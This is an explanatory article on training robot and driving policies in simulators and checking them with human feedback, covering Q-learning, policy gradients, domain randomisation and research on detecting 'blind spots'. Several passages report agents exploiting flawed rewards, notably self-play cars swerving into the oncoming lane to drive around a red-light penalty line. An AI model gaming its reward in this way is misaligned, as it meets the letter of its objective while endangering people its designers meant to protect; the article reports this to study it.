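# Policies learned in simulation and how human judgement checks them after deployment

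## What a policy is and why it needs checking outside the simulator

Engineers often train robots, driverless cars and other artificial agents in a simulator, a computer model of the setting where the agent will later work. The training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent can distinguish. But simulators leave things out. In the usual example, a car learns to steer, turn and stop in a simulator that has ordinary traffic but no ambulances or fire engines. When a nearby ambulance turns on its siren on a real highway, the car registers a large white vehicle like many it passed in training, and drives on when it should slow down and pull over.

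*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show why more practice in the same simulator cannot fix the fault. The simulator never produces the case in which driving on is wrong. Even if it did, the car would receive the same description for the ambulance and the large white car, and because its policy gives one action per description, it would have to treat the two alike.

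The example has two versions, which differ in what the car can perceive. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an account for general readers from MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory (CSAIL), describes a car that lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that can perceive the difference but has learned to ignore it because, like the colour of the trees, it never mattered in the simulator. Both cars behave the same way on the road, but the second can learn to use the signal it ignores, while the first needs a new sensor or a person's help.

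### States, observations and policies

Work on such agents mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The state is the actual situation, including the road, the vehicles on it, and the fact that one of them is an ambulance. The observation is the situation as the agent represents it. On the simulated highway that Ramakrishnan and colleagues built for their 2019 experiments, the agent represented each situation as a list of yes-or-no features. Five gave the agent's lane, 27 gave the positions of the nearest cars, and two more sets of 27 gave the positions of the nearest trucks and ambulances. Another 20 described trees and were irrelevant to driving. An action is something the agent can do next, and on that highway it could move left, move right or stay in its lane. The simulator used for training had no ambulances,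 so the ambulance features were never set to "yes" and the agent had no chance to learn what they meant.

After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that designers set so that a high total means the task was done well. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, so it has to consider an action's later effects as well as its immediate reward. An action's Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. Suppose the car has learned in the simulator that, next to a large white vehicle, driving on has a Q-value of 10 and pulling over has a Q-value of 4. Both numbers are right for the simulator. Next to a real ambulance the true values might be −50 and 8, but the car's observation is the same, so it still uses 10 and 4 and drives on, with nothing in those values to make it hesitate.

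The formal model behind these words is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$ made up of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function $\pi: S \to \Delta(A)$, which gives each state a probability distribution over actions; a deterministic policy gives it a single action. The Q-value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$ is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a sensor model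 that maps states to observations. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a POMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP when the sensors deliver the full state without noise.

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) models the simulator as an MDP and the real world as a POMDP. The set of states in the simulator becomes the set of observations in the real world, so information that fully describes the state in the simulator describes only part of it in the real world. If an MDP's transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time, at least one optimal policy needs only the current state. In a POMDP, there is no guarantee that any policy based only on the current observation is optimal.

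In the general theory of POMDPs, an agent with a partial view keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it from past actions and observations. This would help a car that was uncertain whether an ambulance was nearby, but it does little if the car's simulator contained no ambulances, because its model then has no such state to assign a probability to.

### Practice in the simulator, mistakes in the world

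Training directly on real roads and real robots is difficult because of the amount of practice involved. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware. The robot would wear out and sometimes break, and someone would have to stand by throughout to set it back on its feet. A simulator runs faster than real time, and a fall in it damages nothing. Aljalbout and colleagues add that current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and that researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, which is impossible in the real world. Policies trained in simulation can perform very well, and some have beaten human champions at drone racing.

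The same survey also states that no simulator is perfect. A policy may score well by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites navigation policies that learned to take shortcuts through space a real robot could not cross. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the differences between simulator and world that make a policy do worse in the world.

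One way to measure the damage is to compare a policy's expected total reward in simulation with its expected total reward in the world. This is a sensible measure of general competence but a poor measure of safety, because it is an average. A car that errs only beside ambulances may have a barely lower average, because ambulances are rare. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes a related point about robots that handle objects: a policy can remain successful at its task on real hardware while still relying on an invalid safety assumption. Finding such errors requires examining the policy situation by situation.

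Better simulators reduce the number of errors, and so does training on many random variants of the same task. An agent can also estimate its own uncertainty and act carefully where it is high. A robot, for example, might slow down where it cannot predict collisions well. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) accept that these methods help, but object that they assume the agent's representation of the world is good enough. Where it isn't, the uncertainty estimates are misleading too, and the agent makes its worst mistakes while it is confident, so someone who can see the full state has to point out that something is wrong.

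### How people check a policy

After the agent learns a policy in the simulator, a person helps check it on the real task in one of two ways. The person either watches the agent act and corrects it, or does the task while the agent compares each of the person's actions with the one its own policy would have chosen. Either way, the agent records verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", each with the observation it had at the time. Verdicts on the same observation will often conflict. For example, a car that observes an ambulance only as a large white vehicle may pass forty such vehicles without the person objecting, and then the person grabs the wheel beside the forty-first because it is an ambulance. A statistical procedure combines the conflicting verdicts into an estimate of how likely the policy is to fail at that observation, and a classifier extends the estimates to observations that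 nobody has judged. The agent can then ask for help or hand over control where the risk is high, and engineers can change the policy.

The estimates can be extended to observations nobody has judged only if errors correlate with features the agent perceives, an assumption Ramakrishnan and colleagues state in their 2018 paper. A car that cannot recognise an ambulance may still register size and colour, and if ambulances tend to be large and white, a few judgements will teach it to be cautious around large white vehicles in general. If emergency vehicles came in every size and colour, the car could learn almost nothing about the next one from a judgement on the last.

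"Deployment" covers several stages in this work. MIT CSAIL uses the word first for trial runs, in which a person might sit in the driver's seat and take the wheel when the car errs, and later for operation in which the agent acts by itself but asks a person what to do where an error seems likely. A further stage is unsupervised use, with nobody on call. The policy may be identical at every stage, but how quickly a person can step in differs. In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues put the check even earlier. They collect people's demonstrations in a restricted version of the real setting, where the people are comfortable, before the agent has taken any action in the world.

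This form of the check comes from a group at MIT and Microsoft Research. Ramya Ramakrishnan, then a graduate student at MIT, was first author of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers. She wrote them with Julie Shah of MIT and Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft joined them for the 2019 paper. The 2018 paper set up the problem and assumed a helper who always knows the right action. The 2019 paper dropped that assumption because people have blind spots too. For example, a driver may recognise every ambulance but be uneasy on a highway full of trucks. The agent and the person should therefore each act where the other is weak. The 2020 paper returned to the original set-up, but with a helper who sometimes demonstrates poor actions and an agent whose simulator policy is suboptimal. The method did as well as before, and occasionally better.

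All the experiments ran on computers, using versions of two video games, Catcher and Flappy Bird, and the simulated highway. In each case, the "real world" was an altered copy of the training environment, and a program took the person's place. The results are therefore good evidence that the procedure can find errors that the experimenters had built in and could count, but weak evidence about drivers who get bored or react late. MIT CSAIL names real cars and robots as the next step.

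Before 2018, work on learning agents mostly used human feedback to change the policy directly. A person approved, objected or showed a better action, and the agent changed what it did. TRANSIC, a robot manipulation system discussed in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, still takes this approach, using people's corrections during operation to repair gaps that the simulator did not model. The MIT and Microsoft group wanted to use feedback to map where the policy fails, and did not change the policy itself.

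Their main reason is that updating the policy after the ambulance incident changes the car's behaviour toward everything that looks the same, so it may begin pulling over for large white cars on a fast road. With a map, the car can keep the old action as a default and ask before using it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave a further reason in 2019, that learning the right action everywhere can take much more data than learning where the current actions are doubtful.

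But a map of blind spots corrects nothing by itself. When the agent has to act, the map helps only if someone is there to answer its questions, and an agent that asks too often wears that person out. The group did not regard the map as a substitute for repair, and in 2018 they described discovering blind spots as the step that makes it possible to improve the agent's representation and then its policy. How far repair can go depends on why the car has the blind spot. If it merely learned to ignore ambulances, engineers who know about the fault can add ambulances to the simulator and retrain it. If it has no way of perceiving them, it will have to keep asking for help until someone fits a better sensor.

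## How a policy is learned in simulation

The agent acts in a simulator, which computes what happens next and returns a reward. A learning algorithm uses that reward to adjust the policy, and the cycle repeats millions or billions of times. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, adjusts estimates of Q-values and derives the policy from them. It is simple enough to work through by hand. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, and several large driving systems of 2026 rely on them.

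### Q-learning with a table

In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each entry holds the current estimate of one Q-value, and all entries can start at zero. The agent's features describe the simulator completely, so the state and the observation are the same during training, and $s$ can stand for both.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, break learning into small steps. The agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and observes the next state $s'$. Then it changes a single entry of the table:

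$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket holds the difference between a new estimate and the old one, $Q(s,a)$. The new estimate is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action the table lists for the next state. The update moves the table entry toward the new estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far. With $\alpha = 1$, each new estimate would completely replace the old one, which is a bad idea when outcomes depend partly on chance.

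The agent does not need to know the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, because acting in the simulator supplies samples from them. It also does not have to act well while it learns. The term with the maximum uses the value of the best known action in the next state, whichever action the agent actually takes there, so the agent can still learn the value of skilled behaviour.

In Catcher, one of the games that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, a fruit appears at the top of the screen in a random column and falls straight down at constant speed. The agent controls a paddle at the bottom, which can move left, move right or stay still. The state consists of the paddle's column $x_p$, the fruit's column $x_f$ and the fruit's height $y_f$. The reward is $W - |x_p - x_f|$, where $W$ is the width of the screen, so it is highest when the paddle is directly under the fruit and drops by one for each column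 of distance.

Suppose the screen is 10 columns wide and the paddle is two columns to the left of the fruit. The agent moves right, which leaves a distance of 1 and earns a reward of 9. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a table full of zeros, the entry for "move right" in that state becomes

$$0 + 0.5\,[9 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0] = 4.5$$

Some time later the same state comes up again and the agent makes the same move. By now, other practice has raised the best entry for the next state to 5, and the update gives

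$$4.5 + 0.5\,[9 + 0.9 \times 5 - 4.5] = 9.0$$

The immediate reward was 9 both times, but the second update also includes some of the value of later states. Updates like this spread value backwards through the table, from each state to the states that lead to it. The entry will keep rising as the entries after it rise. It cannot exceed 100, because no single reward exceeds 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 limits the total to $10/(1-0.9)$.

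The policy depends only on the order of the entries in a row, and the order is often right long before the numbers are. If the agent also tries the other two moves once each from the same starting state, staying earns 8 and gives an entry of 4.0, while moving left earns 7 and gives 3.5, so "move right" already has the highest entry. When training stops, the policy is $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, which takes the action with the highest entry in the current state's row. In Catcher, this policy moves the paddle to the fruit's column and keeps it there.

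An agent that followed this rule from the start could get stuck. If its first move in that state had been to the left, the entry for that move would have become 3.5 while the other two were still zero, and the agent would have kept moving away from the fruit. The agent therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse. A common method is to act at random in, say, one step out of ten and to lower that share as training goes on.

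Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if three conditions hold. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink, but not too fast (for each state and action, they must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number). No training run can include infinitely many trials, but training in a simulator comes closer than training on a road.

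Random exploration works badly when rewards are rare, because the agent seldom reaches one to learn from. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal 5 to 15 metres away. It received 10 points for arriving, lost 10 for a collision and got nothing for anything else. Q-learning with a neural network was ineffective by itself, but it succeeded after 350 to 500 hints such as "more to the left", which a program supplied in place of a person. Designers can also avoid the problem as Catcher does, by giving a small reward for every step in the right direction. But then the agent learns to collect those rewards, which reflect only the designer's guess at what leads to success.

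### From the table to a neural network

Catcher has 1,000 states on a grid of 10 columns and 10 rows, and its table has 3,000 entries. The 106 yes-or-no features of the simulated highway allow $2^{106}$ combinations, or about $8 \times 10^{31}$. Many of these can never occur, but an agent could practise for centuries and still meet mostly rows it had not visited, and the problem is far worse with camera images.

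For large problems, a neural network therefore replaces the table. The network is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes the state and returns an estimated Q-value for each action. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the squared difference between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')$. Each adjustment changes the estimates for many similar states at once, rather than a single table entry, so what the car learns about overtaking a lorry in one lane more or less carries over to the next lane.

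Q-learning with a neural network is not guaranteed to converge. Watkins and Dayan warned that the method may fail to do so without a look-up table. Each update to the network also changes the targets it is trained to match, and successive moments in a game are so similar that the network can overfit to the latest few. The standard remedies are to store past steps and train on random samples of them, and to compute the targets with an older copy of the network that is refreshed only occasionally. In 2015, Google DeepMind reported that an agent using both remedies played 49 Atari games at roughly the level of a professional games tester.

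Errors in a policy are also harder to find in a network than in a table, where an entry that the agent never updated is easy to spot. A network returns a number for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and a well-tested estimate looks no different from an accident of the network's parameters. In a network trained on the simulated highway, for example, the parameters attached to the unused ambulance features would have received no corrections and would still have their initial random values.

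### Policy gradients

Q-learning must find the action with the highest value at every step. With three moves that is trivial, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. A policy-gradient method avoids the search by having the network output the policy itself, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, as a probability for each move or a probability distribution over steering angles. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected total reward under that policy, learning consists of repeatedly moving $\theta$ a short way in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. That direction is

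$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)$ says how strongly to apply that change, and with which sign. It is the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy might take there, weighted by their probabilities. Actions that turn out better than the policy's average therefore become more likely, and worse ones less likely. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over runs of the current policy, which the algorithm estimates by letting the policy act in the simulator. (Many implementations drop the factor $\gamma^t$.)

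In Catcher, suppose moving right, staying and moving left have Q-values of 9, 8 and 7, and the policy still chooses each with probability one third. The average Q-value is 8, so the advantages are 1, 0 and −1. Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable score per move and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. A step of size 0.3 along the gradient then changes the probabilities to about 37, 33 and 30 per cent. Thousands of such steps make moving right nearly certain.

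In practice, the algorithm estimates the advantages from a limited number of runs, and a long step based on a bad estimate can ruin a policy that took days to learn. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published by John Schulman and colleagues in 2017, discourages such steps. It tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and once an update has pushed that ratio out of a narrow band around 1, pushing it further doesn't improve the algorithm's objective. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the average value of each state, which the algorithm needs to calculate advantages.

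### Preparing the policy for a different world

Both kinds of algorithm fit the policy to the simulator, including the simulator's mistakes. Domain randomisation counters this by giving the policy many simulators to fit at once. Before each run, the software draws new values for physical properties such as friction, weight or motor strength. If the policy works from images, it also varies the lighting, the textures and the position of the camera. Training then maximises the average over all these variants,

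$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\theta)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is one set of drawn values, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution the designer chose, and $J_\xi(\theta)$ is the expected total reward in that variant. The hope is that the real world will look to the policy like one more variant. There is some support for it from physical robots: Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2018 project in which randomised synthetic data improved a real robot's grasping.

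Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show how much a small amount of variation can matter. They trained driving policies at the University of Tartu in a simplified traffic simulator built on a map of the city. In early trials the cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible for a real car, so the team limited the tyres' grip and drew a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. The simulator also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The team then moved the policies to CARLA, a driving simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics. Policies trained without the hidden steering and acceleration factors steered too much or too little there and made no meaningful progress. Because CARLA is also a simulator, this is only indirect evidence about real cars.

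The team limited the grip because someone had noticed the impossible cornering. Randomisation likewise can cover a gap only if a designer thought of the property in question and chose a range that includes its real value. For the car that passes ambulances, varying the colour and size of ordinary traffic would not help, and might do harm by giving it more practice at driving past large white vehicles. Where a gap remains, engineers can keep the policy and train a residual policy, which adds a small correction to its actions.

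Engineers use teacher–student training when the simulator has data that the agent's sensors can't provide. A simulator holds the exact position and speed of every vehicle, but a real car may have only cameras. Learning from images by trial and error is slow because the simulator must render a picture at every step. Engineers therefore first train a teacher policy on the exact data, then train a student policy, which receives only images, to copy what the teacher does in the same scenes.

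*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes such a pair. The teacher's input includes the positions of up to 96 other road users over the last 0.8 seconds, a map of the surroundings and the state of the traffic lights. The teacher learns from scratch with PPO, without imitating human drivers. The student receives images from several cameras and proposes several short trajectories, and training moves the closest one towards the teacher's. A student that proposed only one trajectory could average two good manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, and steer into the obstacle.

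The student can copy the teacher only to the extent that the student's images contain the information the teacher uses. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student's images show only the van, as they do in scenes where there is no pedestrian and the teacher doesn't brake. The student can learn to slow down a little near vans, but not to tell the two cases apart. The teacher has access to everything in the simulator, but the student can't learn from it about anything the simulator leaves out.

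### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent progress in driving comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy drive many or all of the cars in the simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes. Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025, went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Self-play can also work without recorded human driving. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports training a teacher policy on real street maps without human trajectories, using 16 graphics processors that together simulated about 3 million agent steps per second.

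Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach on a single graphics processor. In eight to ten days, one of their two policies gathered 630 years of simulated driving experience and the other, a slower but more complex network, gathered 57. The policies had driving scores of 30 and 29 on a standard set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Part of the difference arose because the Tartu simulator did not represent some rules as CARLA does. The team plans to run a policy in a real car in Tartu, but has published only simulator tests.

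Xiaomi trained on a far larger scale, running up to 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel on 96 graphics processors. On one benchmark of recorded driving scenes, the camera-only student scored 95.3, while the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8. This is a strong result for a system that never copied a human trajectory, but the benchmark uses a formula to rate short stretches of driving and cannot establish that the car is safer than a person on the road. For real-world deployment, the team trains the teacher with self-play, because replayed or rule-based traffic does not react to the car as real drivers do. Self-play added little to the teacher's own benchmark score. The team attributes this to the other cars in that benchmark, which also follow simple rules, so more natural interaction earns no extra points.

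One advantage of self-play is that the agent gets into bad situations and has to recover from them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with a car that starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the same network trained to imitate human drivers turns too little and drifts off the road. Human drivers seldom get that close to the edge, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover.

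The corresponding weakness is that the agent learns to share the road with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would. This reintroduces human examples and implies that the original reward left out something that matters on a real road.

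*XPACE* (Wei, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example with a measured result on a physical robot, and its simulator is a learned world model instead of a programmed one. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts, from video, what the camera will show next if the robot moves in a given way. The team trained theirs at the Chinese company XPENG on 5,000 hours of human and robot video, together with recordings of failures. They added the failures because a model that has seen only successful attempts tends to predict success even when the robot makes the wrong movement.

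The team used this model to generate examples of recovering from mistakes. It took a recorded demonstration, had the model render the robot's hand drifting off course and coming back, and attached the rest of the real recording. It then discarded clips in which the scene did not return to its starting point and trained the policy to imitate the remaining recoveries, which made up 8 per cent of the training mixture. On a real humanoid robot, with 20 attempts per task before and after, the overall success rate rose from 61.7 to 86.7 per cent. Successes rose from 16 to 18 at putting a banana in a basket, from 10 to 19 at pouring water and from 11 to 15 at handing over a can of cola.

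The improvement at pouring is too large to be luck, but this is less clear for the other two tasks. Wei and colleagues also note that the comparison does not separate the effect of the recovery clips from the effect of the additional training. The policy learned by imitation, without a reward, so the experiment supports using learned simulators for practice but provides little evidence about Q-learning or policy gradients inside them. A learned simulator also has omissions, which are probably harder to list because they come from its footage instead of a programmer's choices.

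### What "best action" means

Q-learning converges, when it does, to the values that satisfy

$$Q^*_{\text{sim}}(s,a) = R_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*_{\text{sim}}(s',a')$$

The best action in state $s$ is the one with the highest $Q^*_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$, which is computed from the simulator's reward $R_{\text{sim}}$ and dynamics $P_{\text{sim}}$. Policy gradient methods move towards a maximum defined by the same reward and dynamics. Longer training brings the policy closer to that maximum, even if it differs from the best policy in the real world.

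The Tartu policies learned in a simulator that represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that in about 16 per cent the car had swerved into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line. This earned a high reward in the simulator because the car made progress without incurring the penalty. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The cars also drove through stop signs when no other vehicle was near, because the team's map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and the reward did not require a full stop.

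Using more computation to choose an action cannot reveal flaws in the simulator's standard for a good action. Before acting, Xiaomi's teacher can simulate several possible actions a few steps ahead and score the outcomes, which raised its average score on another driving benchmark from 93.01 to 93.57. But the scoring uses the same reward and critic as training, so the search only finds actions that are better by the simulator's standard.

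The Catcher agent has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Its reward measures only the distance to the fruit, and in the training version every fruit is worth catching. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added harmful fruit to the version that served as the real world, but moving under that fruit still had the highest learned value.

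## What the simulator leaves out

Harmful fruit in a video game is about the simplest thing a simulator can leave out. A simulator of a real car or robot usually has several flaws at once, and they need different fixes.

### Kinds of gap

The simulator's dynamics may be wrong, so an action that worked in training has a different result in the world. The Tartu driving policies that steered too much or too little in CARLA had this problem. The simulator's images may be wrong, so the agent misreads a scene it would otherwise handle well. The reward may also be wrong. When the Tartu cars learned to drive around the end of a red-light line, the simulator calculated their path correctly but rewarded them for taking it.

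Errors in a simulator's dynamics and errors in its images are hard to tell apart by watching the robot. A robot that knocks over a cup may have misjudged how its arm would move or where the cup was. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *PolaRiS*, which turns short videos of a real scene into a simulation for testing robot arms. They built two hybrids of a real arm and its simulated copy. In one, the policy received real camera images while the arm followed the joint positions that the simulator computed. In the other, the real arm moved freely and the policy received simulated images. Simulated motion did not reduce performance, but simulated images reduced it by about 25 per cent over three tasks. The team suspects that the drop came from details a person would hardly notice, such as slightly different lighting or missing shadows between objects.

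The policy in that experiment had learned from real robots, so it was transferred from the real world to the simulator. The test also covered only one policy. Driving around a wet bend depends far more on dynamics than picking up a cup with a robot arm.

Better physics and graphics do not help if the agent lacks the information it needs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2018) study features that the agent cannot perceive at all. An expert could add those features to the simulator only if they knew beforehand which ones mattered. When a neural network learns its own representation of the world, there is no list of features to add to.

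Ramakrishnan and colleagues' 2019 paper deals with features that the agent perceives but has learned to ignore. The simulator in that paper is right about every state it contains, but it contains too few states. In the 2018 set-up, a missing feature usually makes the dynamics or the reward wrong as well, because what happens next, or how good it is, depends on that feature. The reward in Catcher, for example, is wrong because the simulator does not represent bad fruit.

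### What counts as a blind spot

Researchers use the term "aliasing" for the case in which different real states look identical to the agent. Let $O(s)$ be the observation that the agent has in the real state $s$, and let $U(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in that state and 0 if it is acceptable, by whatever standard the person checking applies. In the definition that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use, an observation $o$ is a blind spot if

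$$\exists\, s \in S_{\text{real}} \;\text{ such that }\; O(s) = o \;\text{ and }\; U(s, \pi_{\text{sim}}(o)) = 1$$

An observation $o$ is a blind spot if at least one real state looks like $o$ to the agent and the action it learned in simulation is unacceptable in that state. In the ambulance example, "large white vehicle ahead" is a blind spot for the car, even though driving on is right for nearly every large white vehicle.

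An observation is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in even one of the states that look the same to it. A single reliable verdict of "unacceptable" on the agent's own action therefore proves that the observation is a blind spot, and later successes don't change that. No number of "acceptable" verdicts can prove that it isn't one, because the action may be unacceptable in the next state that looks the same.

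Repeated acceptable verdicts make it less likely that bad states are common. If a share $q$ of the encounters behind an observation is bad, and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ acceptable verdicts in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Suppose that one large white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, and that the car handles every ambulance badly. A person who watched the car pass 40 large white vehicles would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would take 598 vehicles to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Even then, a clean record would only be good evidence that ambulances make up less than about half a per cent of such vehicles.

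The definition also leaves out how often the error occurs. An observation that hides one ambulance among a million vehicles is as much a blind spot as one that hides an ambulance every other time. So even if a model gives an observation a 90 per cent probability of being a blind spot, the agent may go wrong there very rarely. Someone deciding how much supervision the car needs would want to know that probability, how often the error occurs and how bad it would be.

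The 2019 paper attaches the term to real states instead. A state belongs to a blind spot if the agent's action there is worth less than the best action by more than a margin $\varepsilon$:

$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{sim}}(s)) > \varepsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the real world and $Q^*$ gives its Q-values. This definition puts the ambulance in the blind spot but not the white car next to it, so it suits an agent that could learn to tell them apart. Neither $\pi^*$ nor $Q^*$ is known in practice, so the agent has to infer its blind spots from people's behaviour. From here on, "blind spot" has the first meaning.

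### Two altered games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues built blind spots of this kind into altered versions of Catcher and Flappy Bird.

In the altered Catcher, the left half of the screen works exactly as in training. On the right half, each fruit is ordinary with probability $p$ and bad otherwise. The agent's three features do not include the kind of fruit, so it cannot tell the two apart. A bad fruit gives a reward equal to the paddle's distance from it in columns, but a penalty of 100 if the paddle is directly underneath, which is where the trained agent moves it.

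In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between upper and lower pipes. At each step it can move the bird up or do nothing and let gravity pull it down. It observes the heights of the two pipes, the bird's height and speed, and the distance to the pipes. In training it earns 10 for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing and earns 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to stay high and swoop down into the low gaps.

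The altered version has steel pipes and copper pipes, and the agent cannot perceive the material. In the game's story, copper pipes near the ground let a strong wind through, so the bird should approach them low. The game represents this danger by giving a reward of 0.1 for flying low near these pipes and a penalty of 100 for flying high. Near steel pipes, the old policy is still right.

The two games test different kinds of mistake. In Catcher the agent heads for the wrong place, whereas in Flappy Bird it heads for the right place, the gap between the pipes, but makes mistakes on the way there.

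### Why retraining on average reward is not enough

A simplified version of Catcher shows what would happen if the agent went on learning in the altered game, where it would experience the penalties itself. Suppose the screen is 10 columns wide and the agent makes one choice for each fruit, either to move directly under it (distance 0) or to stop one column away (distance 1).

| | Good fruit | Bad fruit | Average with 0.5% bad | Average with 2% bad |
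|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0 | 10 | −100 | 9.45 | 7.80 |
| Distance 1 | 9 | 1 | 8.96 | 8.84 |

If the share of bad fruit is $q$, moving under the fruit earns $10 - 110q$ on average and stopping short earns $9 - 8q$. With 0.5 per cent bad fruit, moving under it is better, so an agent that has learned the averages perfectly still goes under every bad fruit. Over 1,000 fruits, it gains 995 points on the good ones and loses 505 on the five bad ones, compared with stopping short each time. The agent has taken the penalties into account, but they are too rare to change what it does.

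With 2 per cent bad fruit, stopping short is better. The agent then stays away from all 1,000 fruits, missing 980 good ones to avoid 20 bad ones. Stopping short becomes the better choice above $q = 1/102$, just under 1 per cent bad fruit. A designer who wanted more caution could raise the penalty from 100 to 1,000, but this would only lower the threshold to about 0.1 per cent.

The agent never both catches the good fruit and avoids the bad, whatever the value of $q$ or the penalty. That would require two different actions for the same observation, and the policy produces only one. An agent that could see which fruit was bad would average 9.96 with 0.5 per cent bad fruit and 9.82 with 2 per cent. These figures exceed the best averages in the table by about 0.5 and 1.0 points per fruit, which is the most that having someone identify each fruit could be worth on average.

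Retraining would also require the agent to make mistakes, because it has to stand under bad fruit to learn that the fruit is bad. A car on the road would have no score to learn from, since nobody calculates its reward as it drives.

The argument depends on aliasing, where the agent cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions. If the agent can detect the relevant feature but has learned to ignore it, retraining can work well, and the obstacle is finding enough examples safely.

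### Why the agent does not notice

One common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random starting points and see where their outputs differ. They tend to differ in situations that were rare in training. The Catcher agent trained only on good fruit, which fell in every column, so all the copies learn to move the paddle underneath. When a bad fruit falls, their input is three numbers that were common in training, so they all move the paddle under it too. More training in the same simulator would only make their outputs more alike.

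A novelty detector measures how far a new input lies from the training inputs. It fails on bad fruit because that distance is zero. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that such detectors depend on having features that distinguish new cases from old ones, and this agent lacks those features.

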